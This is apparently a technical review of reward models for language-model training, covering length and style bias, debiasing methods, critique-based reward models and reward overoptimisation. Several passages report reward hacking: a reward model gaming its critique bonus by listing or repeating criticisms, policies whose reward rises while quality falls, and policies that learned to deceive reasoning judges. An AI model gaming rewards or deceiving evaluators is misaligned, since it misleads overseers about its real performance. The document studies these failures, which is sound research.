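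SOLAR, a chat model that the researchers used as a scorer, did better when the correct answer was plainer. Several recent reward models also tend to favor plainer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy, while several newer ones chose it less often when it was wordy and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

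Reward models can rely on superficial features other than length. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also found that scores depended on the order of options and on whether an answer resembled a particular language model's writing.

Style remains a problem even for models that do well on RM-Bench. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models on Hard pairs from RM-Bench and on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of cases where style and preference conflict, which they built from public votes on chatbot answers. Accuracy averaged 52.5% on the RM-Bench pairs and 32.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. The model that did best on the RM-Bench pairs, a small one from the carefully curated Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored 60.0% on them but only 22.9% on Arena-StyleConflict.

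### Why did Chat and Chat Hard move in opposite directions?

Ye and colleagues didn't test style directly, but two of their RewardBench scores provide indirect evidence. After training on 5,000 pairs without critiques, the Command-35B reward model chose the better answer in 24.9% of Chat pairs and 69.3% of Chat Hard pairs. The Chat score is too far below 50% to be explained by sampling error, so something made the model systematically prefer the worse answer. Accuracy was above chance on Safety and Reasoning, which rules out a reversed sign in the scores.

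Reward models usually score higher on Chat than on Chat Hard. In tests by Lambert and colleagues, for example, Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard. Most Chat pairs compare an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, so the better answer also tends to look better. About 70% of Chat Hard pairs are adversarial, and the worse answer may be a fluent reply to a slightly different instruction. Starling-RM-34B scored 31.3% on one group of these adversarial pairs, compared with 91.0% on ordinary pairs from the same collection.

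A preference for plain answers would explain Command-35B's scores. Suppose appearance decides 70% of its verdicts, and content decides the other 30%, of which 60% are right. Suppose also that the better answer looks more polished in 90% of Chat pairs but only 25% of Chat Hard pairs. A model that prefers plain answers would then score

Chat: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

Chat Hard: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.71.

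If the model preferred polished answers instead, and nothing else changed, it would score 81% on Chat and about 36% on Chat Hard. Ye and colleagues report that scores moved in these directions as the training set grew, with Chat rising to about 91% and Chat Hard falling. Perhaps the 5,000 pairs happened to favour plain answers, while the larger sets favoured fuller ones, as is usual.

This explanation is an inference, because the researchers don't report the lengths or formats of the winning and losing answers. In the one training pair they print, the longer poem won. But all three starting models, trained on the same 5,000 pairs, scored below 40% on Chat without critiques, so the data is a more likely cause than any particular model. An error in how the experiment handled long answers could also have caused these scores.

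The effect of critiques on the two scores varied with the critic. The last column shows the Chat Hard score minus the Chat score, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Critic | Chat | Chat Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B base | None | 20.1% | 64.3% | 44 |
| LLaMA2-7B base | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7% | 49.3% | −7 |
| LLaMA2-7B base | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5% | 70.0% | 45 |
| Command-35B base | None | 24.9% | 69.3% | 44 |
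| Command-35B base | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3% | 79.6% | 41 |
| Command R | None | 38.6% | 73.9% | 35 |
| Command R | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0% | 82.5% | 44 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised both scores for both base models. A change in the preferred style would have raised one score and lowered the other, so the critiques probably improved the judgement of content. They don't seem to have reduced the reliance on appearance. Under the assumptions above, the difference between the two scores depends only on how many verdicts are based on appearance, and that difference barely changed for the base models and grew for Command R. If 70% of verdicts were still based on appearance but the rest were right 90% of the time instead of 60%, the model would score 34% on Chat and about 80% on Chat Hard. Command-35B's actual scores with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques were close to these.

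The critics probably had the information needed to do better on Chat. When Command R+ was given both answers together, it judged Chat pairs far more accurately than the Command-35B reward model did using critiques that Command R+ wrote for each answer separately. Either the critiques left out what made one answer better, or the reward model gave them too little weight.

Ye and colleagues also report that as the training set grew, accuracy on Chat Hard fell less with Command R+'s critiques than without them, which they interpret as greater robustness. The critiques could plausibly have helped, since a critic that reads the prompt can point out that an answer responds to a different request. But accuracy still fell, so the critiques seem to have weakened the reward model's growing preference for polished answers without preventing it.

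### What the critic may pass on

In the table, the pattern reversed only with critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat. With these critiques, the LLaMA2-7B reward model gained 37 points on Chat and lost 15 on Chat Hard, as would happen if the model had learned a preference for polished answers from the critiques. But its accuracy also fell on Safety and Reasoning, and three of its four scores ended within 7 points of chance. Unreliable critiques may simply have made it harder for the model to learn from the labels.

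A more direct test would reword a critique in a warmer tone, keep its claims the same and check whether the score rises. Another would give each answer a critique written for a different answer. If accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, the critique's content would matter little. Ye and colleagues report neither test, so their results don't show whether the reward model responds to a critique's claims or its tone.

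A critic might also favour answers from a related language model. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base-model family slightly higher. In their own experiments, they found a broader sensitivity to the styles of particular models, which was hard to remove with a simple correction. These tests used reward models without critiques. If developers use related models as critic and policy, the same preference could enter through the critiques, but Ye, Ankner, Yu and their colleagues didn't measure this.

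Generative reward models can have a similar problem even though they write their own critiques. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model rewarded only for its verdict can choose by length or style and then write judgements that support its choice. In the paper's experiment, training this way raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of judgements on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The result is consistent with the paper's argument, but it doesn't show that length or style determined the verdicts.

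### Removing bias without critiques

Developers can also try to remove a bias from the training data. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. For the general questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Before balancing, that reward model had apparently learned mostly to give longer answers higher scores. For the machine-labelled conversations, balancing reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. Data augmentation, which adds artificial training pairs, worked better, reducing the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without lowering accuracy.

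Other methods change a reward model after training. Its last layer computes the score from an internal representation of the answer, *h*, using a set of weights, *w*:

score = *w*·*h* + constant.

*BiasReducer* finds a direction *c* in which the representation changes with a feature such as length. It then subtracts some or all of the part of *w* that lies along this direction:

*w*′ = *w* − λ (*w*·*c* / *c*·*c*) *c*.

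With λ = 1, the edit removes that part completely. Fein and colleagues instead subtract the direction from the representation. At full strength, both methods give the same scores if they use the same direction.

For example, let *h* consist of one number for correctness and one for length, with *w* = (2, 1) and a constant of zero. A short right answer, (1, 0), scores 2, while a long wrong answer, (0, 3), scores 3. If *c* is (0, 1), the full edit changes the weights to (2, 0), so the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores 0.

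In a real model, the direction for length may overlap with the one for correctness. If *c* is (0.5, 1), the weights become (1.2, −0.6), and length now lowers an answer's score. A long right answer, (1, 3), scores −0.6, while a short wrong one, (0, 0), scores 0. Fein and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection in newer reward models. *BiasReducer* reduces the risk by choosing a λ that keeps the accuracy loss on a separate set of preference pairs within a fixed limit.

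In tests by Liu, Miao and colleagues, editing the weights for several features raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. RRM, an existing retraining method, reached 56.8%. Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs, which the researchers made by rewriting answers to change one feature at a time, reached 54.5%. On Arena-StyleConflict, the edit raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is about chance.

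Wang and colleagues instead changed how much each human or machine label counted in training. Their method, patterning, estimates how giving a preference pair more weight would affect the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. It then sets weights that should improve the Hard result but worsen the Easy one, and retrains the reward model. A second version sets separate targets for five types of prompt. The table shows averages over five training runs from Gemma 2 9B.

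| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The first version reduced the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17 without any new preference pairs. It gained about as much on Hard as it lost on Easy, and accuracy on Normal fell slightly. The model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the first version and 4.3 in the second. That benchmark is the more independent test because patterning targets RM-Bench's own pairs.

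*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off for two existing length corrections, which consistently improved Hard accuracy and lowered Easy accuracy. This trade-off can be worthwhile, because a policy can easily learn to exploit a preference for length. Reweighting or editing can reduce the influence of a known superficial feature, but neither gives the reward model information about factual errors, such as a wrong date. A good critique might, and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques seem to have helped in this way. The two approaches address different weaknesses, so a developer could reasonably combine them.

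### Which claims about robustness have direct tests?

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether critiques make a reward model less reliant on a superficial feature, using RewardBench's mathematics pairs. When they removed the difference in format between correct and wrong solutions, the plain reward model lost more accuracy than Critic-RM did. This suggests that critiques reduce reliance on format, but the test covered only that feature, in 447 pairs. Ye and colleagues base their claim of greater robustness on Chat Hard, where answers differ in content as well as appearance.

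Higher average scores on RM-Bench are also weak evidence that a reward model relies less on superficial features, even though the benchmark deliberately varies style. In the patterning experiment, the gap between Easy and Hard scores shrank by more than half while the average barely moved. The average can also rise because a model improves at mathematics while becoming no less sensitive to style.

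The comparison by Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggests that this may explain much of the advantage of generative reward models. The eight existing generative models in their table averaged between 66.2% and 74.4% on RM-Bench, and the six scalar models between 52.5% and 68.3%. Seven of the eight also have separate scores for each subject:

| RM-Bench subject | Scalar models | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
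| Chat | 56.4–69.5% | 54.2–69.8% |
| Mathematics | 53.0–71.4% | 67.0–86.4% |

On mathematics, where the generative models can work through the problem before choosing, they did much better than the scalar models. They did no better on chat, where the styles differ most in length. A concise chat answer has about 40 tokens, and a detailed one has 350 to 490. The models differ in age, size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of writing a critique, but it gives little reason to think that critiques made these models less sensitive to style.

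A controlled test would train two copies of the same starting model on the same pairs, one with critiques and one without, and report Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy separately. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy would shrink if critiques made the model rely less on style, and Normal accuracy would rise if they helped it judge content better.

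## What if the verdict is right but the critique is wrong?

A reward model that writes critiques can choose the right answer for a bad reason. For example, it might choose an answer about a treaty because of its length rather than the date it gives. Checking the verdict against the preference label won't reveal this mistake. Outcome-process inconsistency is the share of correct verdicts that come with an unsound critique.

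Four methods from 2026 try to reduce this problem by comparing the model's critique with the reasons that a person or a stronger language model gave for the same choice. They can bring critiques much closer to those reasons, but the gains in accuracy are modest and uneven. They also need annotators to explain their choices for at least some of the pairs.

### A guess is right half the time

A reward model that compares two answers has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time. Training on verdicts then reinforces the lucky guesses along with the critiques that came before them, even if those critiques are wrong. This is the central argument of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a January 2026 study from Alibaba that introduced a method called RM-NLHF. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, by contrast, faulty work rarely leads to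 the correct number by chance. According to the study, developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them as open questions, to prevent guessing. Preference pairs can't be rewritten as open questions. A reward model that picked the best of four answers would guess right only 25% of the time, but annotators would have to read four answers for each label.

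Pure guessing does limited harm because training strengthens the guesses that turn out right and weakens the ones that turn out wrong. Over many pairs, these effects largely cancel out and leave noise that slows learning. Shortcuts such as preferring longer responses are more dangerous because they earn the reward more often than guesses do.

A simple calculation gives the inconsistency that guessing alone would produce. Suppose a reward model either finds the real reason, in which case its verdict is always right, or guesses. If its accuracy is *a*, it guessed wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the pairs. Guesses are right as often as they are wrong, so it also guessed right on a share 1 − *a*. The lucky guesses then make up

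(1 − *a*) / *a*

of its correct verdicts. This is 33% for a model with 75% accuracy and 11% for one with 90%.

### How often do critiques miss the human reasons?

The Alibaba researchers measured the inconsistency on the validation set of HelpSteer3, whose annotators justified their choices in a sentence or two. The table compares their results with the rate that guessing would produce at each model's accuracy on the same dataset.

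| Model | Accuracy | Inconsistency expected from guessing | Measured inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 7B version built from a DeepSeek model | 64.99% | 54% | 44.24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.42% | 24% | 33.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.07% | 22% | 26.10% |

The measured rates are roughly what guessing would produce, but the match is too rough to show that guessing is the cause. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

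To decide whether a critique was sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it with the human one. It listed the core arguments in each, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own, and counted how many matched. If the generated critique has *g* core arguments, the human critique has *h*, and *t* of them match, the similarity is

F1 = 2*t* / (*g* + *h*).

In training, the researchers treat a critique as sound if its F1 is above 0.5. Li and colleagues use the same threshold to measure inconsistency for EnGRICH.

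The evidence that this comparison recognises sound critiques comes from only 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the F1 measure agreed with 45 of the labels. With GPT-5 mini, the cheaper model used for training, it agreed with 42, or 85.7%, with a sampling error of about five percentage points. Models did worse when they judged a critique without seeing the human one, with Gemini 2.5 Pro agreeing with 36 labels and GPT-4o mini with only 13.

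GPT-4o mini's score is what we would expect if it approved nearly every critique and about three quarters of them were unsound. In that case, a judge that rejected every critique would have agreed with about 36 of the 49 labels, only six fewer than GPT-5 mini's 42. The comparison with human reasons probably helps, but 49 examples are too few to estimate how much error it leaves in the measured rates.

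### Is a critique wrong because it differs from the human's?

Some of the mismatches are errors. In an example from the Alibaba study, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model ranks the first answer higher for its structure, and its critique describes both answers as factually correct. The human annotator rejects the second answer for historical inaccuracies. If the annotator is right, the model's critique is wrong about the second answer's accuracy.

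Other mismatches may be harmless. One reader may prefer a poem about the ocean for its rhythm and another for its imagery, and neither is mistaken. The F1 measure would count their reasons as a complete mismatch.

It can also penalise a critique for being thorough. Under the scoring instructions, if the human critique identifies a fatal error, no other human argument counts. Suppose the annotator wrote only that the short answer's date is wrong. A critique that names the wrong date and one other core argument scores 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, and passes. If it adds another core argument, it scores 2/(3 + 1), or 0.5, and fails, even if all three arguments are true.

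*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test. Its judge, Gemini-3-Pro, identifies the decisive reasons in a reference critique and then checks whether the reward model's critique includes them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's inconsistency on HelpSteer3 is 12.4% by this test, less than half the 26.10% in the Alibaba study. But the rate for a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 is 50.7%, higher than the rate for a related 7-billion-parameter model in the Alibaba study. The new test therefore isn't simply more lenient, and rates from the two studies aren't comparable.

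Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the references. For HelpSteer3 it combined the annotators' reasons into one text, and for datasets with only labels it wrote an explanation of the label. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro as a reward model, it had the lowest inconsistency, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and below 2% on two other tests. It may be the best critic in the study, but they were comparing its reasons with references it had written itself.

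Lai and colleagues accept that one choice can have several good justifications. They consider this a minor problem in practice because the strongest models rarely fail the test, which suggests to them that the decisive reasons are fairly objective. But strong models could also agree because they learned from similar data, so their argument is less convincing for questions of taste than for factual errors.

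The human reasons in HelpSteer3 offer a better baseline. Several people explained their choice for each pair, so researchers could measure how often one annotator's reasons match another's. If they matched for only three quarters of the pairs, a 26% inconsistency rate would be about as good as a person's. Until someone makes that comparison, these rates are best treated as disagreement with the reference reasons and only partly as error.

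### Verdict-only training can make critiques worse

Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the judge and the references stay the same. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in two ways on the same data. One version earned a reward for every correct verdict, while the R-Align version earned it only if the critique also contained the decisive reasons from the reference.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Verdicts only | R-Align |
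|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Inconsistency | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | Accuracy | 87.9% | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | Inconsistency | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| PPE Preference | Accuracy | 65.2% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| PPE Preference | Inconsistency | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

Verdict-only training raised accuracy slightly and inconsistency by 7 to 9 points. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs for which the model gave both a correct verdict and a sound critique fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Guessing can't explain this change, because by the formula above, the rise in accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% should have lowered inconsistency from 35% to 32%. The model seems to have learned to reach correct verdicts in a way its critiques don't justify, which fits the finding of Chen, Zhao and colleagues that verdicts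 can improve while judgements on individual criteria get worse.

The effect was much weaker for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Verdict-only training lowered its inconsistency by 1.2 points on HelpSteer3 and raised it by 1.3 and 2.2 points on the other tests. So verdict-only training doesn't always damage critiques, but it does little to prevent damage.

R-Align reduced inconsistency on every test and at both model sizes. Some of this improvement comes from learning to give the kind of reasons that Gemini-3-Pro rates highly, since Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references and judged the result. A cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the checking during training. Accuracy depends less on Gemini-3-Pro's judgment. The larger R-Align model gained 3.9 points in accuracy over verdict-only training on RewardBench 2, but only 0.8 on HelpSteer3 and nothing on PPE Preference. The smaller model's accuracy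 differed by less than one point on every test.

Lai and colleagues argue that unsound critiques matter even when the verdicts are correct, because a policy can exploit the poor reasons behind them. They compared two reward models with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B (74.7% accuracy, 59.0% inconsistency) and the untrained Qwen3-14B (74.1% accuracy, 40.0% inconsistency). A policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. Across all their reward models, the policies' performance correlated at 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 pairs that had both a correct verdict and a sound critique, and at 0.37 with accuracy alone. These figures are suggestive rather than precise, since the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, most of them from the same family.

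### Rewarding reasons that match a person's

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF) adds a bonus for critiques that match the human ones. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct verdict earns 1. If the critique accompanying a correct verdict has an F1 above 0.5, the score rises to 1 + λ, where λ is the size of the bonus. Accuracy fell when the researchers let critiques earn the bonus even if the verdict was wrong.

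Most preference pairs have no human critique to match. The researchers therefore train a second model, which they call MetaRM, to predict the reward from the two answers and the generated critique. Each training step has four parts:

1. The reward model writes several critiques and verdicts for every pair in the batch.
2. Where a pair has a human critique, GPT-5 mini compares it with each generated one to calculate the reward.
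3. MetaRM trains on these rewards, so that it keeps up with changes in the way the reward model writes.
4. MetaRM predicts the bonus for the remaining pairs, and the reward model trains on all of them.

The third part proved important. In tests with two small starting models, a fixed MetaRM became less accurate as training went on, and the resulting reward models scored 0.6 and 0.8 points lower on average. Leaving out MetaRM and giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than ignoring the human critiques. The researchers attributed this to conflicting signals, since the same kind of critique could earn a bonus on one pair and not on another.

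The reward model also learned to earn the bonus without writing better critiques. The researchers first scored critiques by recall, the share of the human arguments they covered. The model learned to list as many criticisms as possible, and its accuracy on the benchmarks fell. F1 discourages such lists, but in long training runs the model began to repeat the same criticism, so the scoring instructions now begin with a check for repetition.

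In the main experiment, 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs (22%) had human critiques. The study reports that the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% accuracy, against 61.6% for the same training without the bonus. The 64.8% figure leaves out one of the seven benchmarks. With all seven, the average is 63.4%, and the gain shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.9. Accuracy still rose on every benchmark, although the human critiques came only from HelpSteer3.

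The critiques changed too. On HelpSteer3's validation set, the model trained with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only model. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. More varied wording doesn't prove that a critique is sound, but the researchers also tested whether the critiques were useful, without relying on agreement with annotators. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise answers and told it to follow only the critique. With critiques from the RM-NLHF model, 87.2% of the revised programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only model, a difference of about eight programs out of 164. On mathematics problems, the difference was 1.4 points.

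RC-GRPO, a method from *Outcome Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), applies a stricter rule. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method splits the human critique into separate reasons and matches each with at most one reason in the generated critique. It scores the match by average precision, a search-engine measure that is higher when matching items come earlier in a list. Suppose an annotator gave two reasons and the model lists three, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83. If the irrelevant reason came first, the average would be (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58.

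RC-GRPO multiplies the score for matching reasons by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong, so a correct verdict with no matching reason gets no reward. R-Align does the same, but RM-NLHF still gives such a verdict a reward of 1. The stricter rule stops rewarding lucky guesses, but it also gives no reward to a correct verdict supported by a good but unusual reason. RC-GRPO also needs a human critique for every pair it trains on.

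### EnGRICH turns reasons into a checklist

RM-NLHF reduces a human critique to a yes-or-no judgement. EnGRICH turns it into a checklist, which keeps more of its content. It scores a critique with Keypoint-F1, the *q* introduced earlier, which is 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*), where *m* points are correct, *u* are missing or incomplete, and *e* are misstated. Keypoint-F1 combines precision, the share of points addressed by the critique that are correct, *m* / (*m* + *e*), with recall, the share of all points that are correct, *m* / (*m* + *u* + *e*). A misstated point lowers both, while a missing point lowers only recall, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does.

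Suppose the checklist for the treaty pair has two points: the long answer's date is right, and the short answer's date is wrong. The reward model writes four critiques and chooses the long answer each time. EnGRICH adds half of *q* to the reward of 1 for a correct verdict, then subtracts the group's average to get the advantage. (Unlike the version of GRPO described earlier, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

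| Critique | *m*, *u*, *e* | *q* | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long answer has the right date and the short one a wrong date | 2, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | +0.23 |
| The long answer has the right date | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | +0.06 |
| Both dates are right, but the long answer is more detailed | 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | −0.02 |
| The long answer is more detailed | 0, 2, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.27 |

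The model would learn nothing from this group if it were trained on verdicts alone, because all four verdicts are correct. With the checklist, training moves the model towards the critique that covers both dates and away from the one that mentions only detail. A critique that gave a different but valid reason would also have a *q* of zero, so the checklist doesn't solve the problem of reasonable disagreement.

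For pairs without human critiques, a language model has to write the checklist. Qwen3.7-Max first turns the human critiques into example checklists, and the checklist writer learns to imitate them without seeing the critiques. It then continues to train alongside the reward model. On each pair, it earns more when its checklist gives higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts than to critiques with wrong ones. If the two scores are *q*₁ and *q*₂, its reward is

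−ln(1 + exp(*q*₂ − *q*₁)),

averaged over all such combinations. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give −0.47, and equal scores give −0.69. Where a human critique exists, the checklist must also rank critiques with equally good verdicts in the same order as the human-based checklist does. On the other pairs, preference labels provide the only guidance.

### EnGRICH against verdict-only training

Li and colleagues compared the methods on their 60,000 preference pairs, including the 12,000 with human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on the seven benchmarks.

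| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| Imitation of human critiques, 12,000 pairs | 61.41% | 65.20% |
| RC-GRPO, 12,000 pairs | 65.86% | 66.60% |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| RM-NLHF, all pairs | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH, all pairs | 69.22% | 70.32% |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by 3.3 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.9 on Gemma3-12B. The sampling error on each average is only about half a point. On Qwen3-4B, the gain ranged from 1.3 points on RM-Bench to 6.4 on HREF, which tests how well human judges think answers follow instructions. The EnGRICH reward model also produced better policies in a later test.

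RM-NLHF barely beat verdict-only training on Qwen3-4B and was slightly worse on Gemma3-12B. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gain was larger in the original RM-NLHF experiments, which used different starting models and almost three times as many pairs. Li and colleagues also reimplemented RM-NLHF as a baseline for their own method and may have tuned it less carefully. Still, the bonus for matching human critiques doesn't seem to help every model.

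Training Qwen3-4B to directly imitate HelpSteer3's human critiques made it worse. The critiques briefly record why someone made a choice, but they may not show a model how to make its own. They were more useful as a standard for checking what the model wrote.

The RC-GRPO result is the most direct evidence on the number of labels needed. On Qwen3-4B, training on 12,000 pairs with human critiques nearly matched verdict-only training on 60,000 pairs, which suggests that one pair with a critique is worth almost five without. On Gemma3-12B, it fell 0.8 points short. The comparison lacks a verdict-only model trained on the same 12,000 pairs. If that model had also come close to 66%, the critiques would have saved no labels.

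### How much comes from the human critiques?

Li and colleagues removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy across the seven benchmarks, calculated from their results, and the inconsistency on HelpSteer3 as judged by GPT-5.5.

| Version | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B inconsistency | Gemma3-12B accuracy | Gemma3-12B inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.22% | 28.09% | 70.32% | 17.14% |
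| No reward for critique quality | 66.94% | 34.17% | 68.15% | 25.81% |
| No second attempt when every verdict is wrong | 68.26% | 30.48% | 69.29% | 19.92% |
| Checklist writer fixed after imitating human-based checklists | 66.24% | 33.85% | 66.68% | 23.02% |
| Checklists used only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.19% | 32.72% | 67.36% | 22.14% |

The last two rows show that human critiques alone did little for accuracy. When the reward model used checklists only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma3-12B was no more accurate than after verdict-only training, and Qwen3-4B kept little more than a third of the gain. The benefit depended on extending the checklists to the other 48,000 pairs and on training the checklist writer further, partly with ordinary preference labels. The human critiques seem to have been a starting point that the labels then improved.

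In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 pairs and labels but varied the number of human critiques between 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Accuracy, the quality of the reward model's critiques and the correctness of the checklists all improved as the number rose. Some of the improvement appeared with the smaller amounts, so a developer might benefit from human critiques on as few as 5% of the pairs. But the accuracy of the model that checks critiques against the list rose only marginally.

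In this test, removing the human critiques also removes the examples the checklist writer starts from, because the stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, supplies worked examples only for pairs with human critiques. To isolate the value of the human critiques, researchers would have to let Qwen3.7-Max write checklists for the same 12,000 pairs from the answers and labels alone. R-Align's references for label-only datasets come from a similar procedure, so a strong model could plausibly replace some of the human writing.

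### What this asks of annotators

None of these experiments reduces the number of preference labels. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH use a label for every pair and human-written reasons for about a fifth of the pairs. For EnGRICH, that fifth is 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people, or 36,000 to 60,000 short justifications if each person wrote one for every pair they judged.

A label with a written reason costs more than a label alone. If a pair with reasons costs *c* times as much as a pair without, adding reasons to a fifth of the dataset raises the total cost by a fraction of 0.2 × (*c* − 1). If *c* is 2, the reasons cost as much as 12,000 more labels. Li and colleagues didn't test whether that many extra labels would also raise accuracy by three points.

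Collecting reasons probably costs least when annotators write them right after choosing an answer. They have already read the conversation and both answers, so writing one or two sentences adds little work. Someone who adds the reasons later has to read everything again. A developer who is still collecting labels can therefore keep the option of using these methods fairly cheaply, while one with a large dataset of labels without reasons has to pay for new annotation or rely on a model's account of why people chose as they did.

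The gains from HelpSteer3 on other benchmarks show that existing human critiques can be reused. The Alibaba researchers warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may transfer poorly to groups with different preferences, such as people in other regions or cultures. A developer who wants a reward model to reflect such a group would need to collect its members' reasons as well as their choices.

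## Do better-scoring reward models produce better language models?

Most of the results so far measure how often a reward model picks the better of two answers from a fixed test set. Developers care about this accuracy because they expect a more accurate reward model to produce a better policy. It usually does when the reward model only chooses from a list of answers. The link is much less reliable in reinforcement learning, since reward models with quite different scores can train equally good policies, and long training can make a policy worse.

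Researchers have rarely tested whether critique-based reward models produce better language models. CLoud and EnGRICH both led to better answers in their creators' experiments, but the gains were modest and the optimisation was light. In a much longer experiment, policies learned to earn high scores by deceiving judges that write out their reasoning.

### Why a rare mistake can matter so much

Suppose a reward model gives far too high a score to any answer that cites an invented source. If 1% of the answers in a test set do this, the fault affects about 2% of the pairs, so it can lower accuracy by at most about two percentage points. But if you sample 100 answers, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one cites an invented source, and that answer will probably score highest. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because each update makes such answers more common. A fixed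 test set can't reveal this because its answers don't depend on the reward model's scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured overoptimisation, in which a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. Measuring real quality would have taken a very large number of human labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored the answers with the gold model.

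The gold score first rose and then fell. To describe the curve, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, then

best-of-N: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

α reflects the early improvement and β the damage from the reward model's errors. Both depend on the reward model's size and training data. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so it grows slowly with *N*, the number of answers per prompt. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when *d* is 2, which takes about 150 answers, and falls to 0.75 by 22,000 answers. At 16 answers, *d* is about 1.35 and the gold score is 0.90, so a best-of-16 test would show most of the improvement but would not reveal the later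 decline.

The decline suggests that the reward model's errors are larger or more systematic in the kinds of answers that optimisation favours. Random error alone wouldn't explain it. If the errors were random and varied as much as real quality does, an answer that scored 2 points above average would on average be 1 point better, so choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve quality, though only by half as much as the scores indicate.

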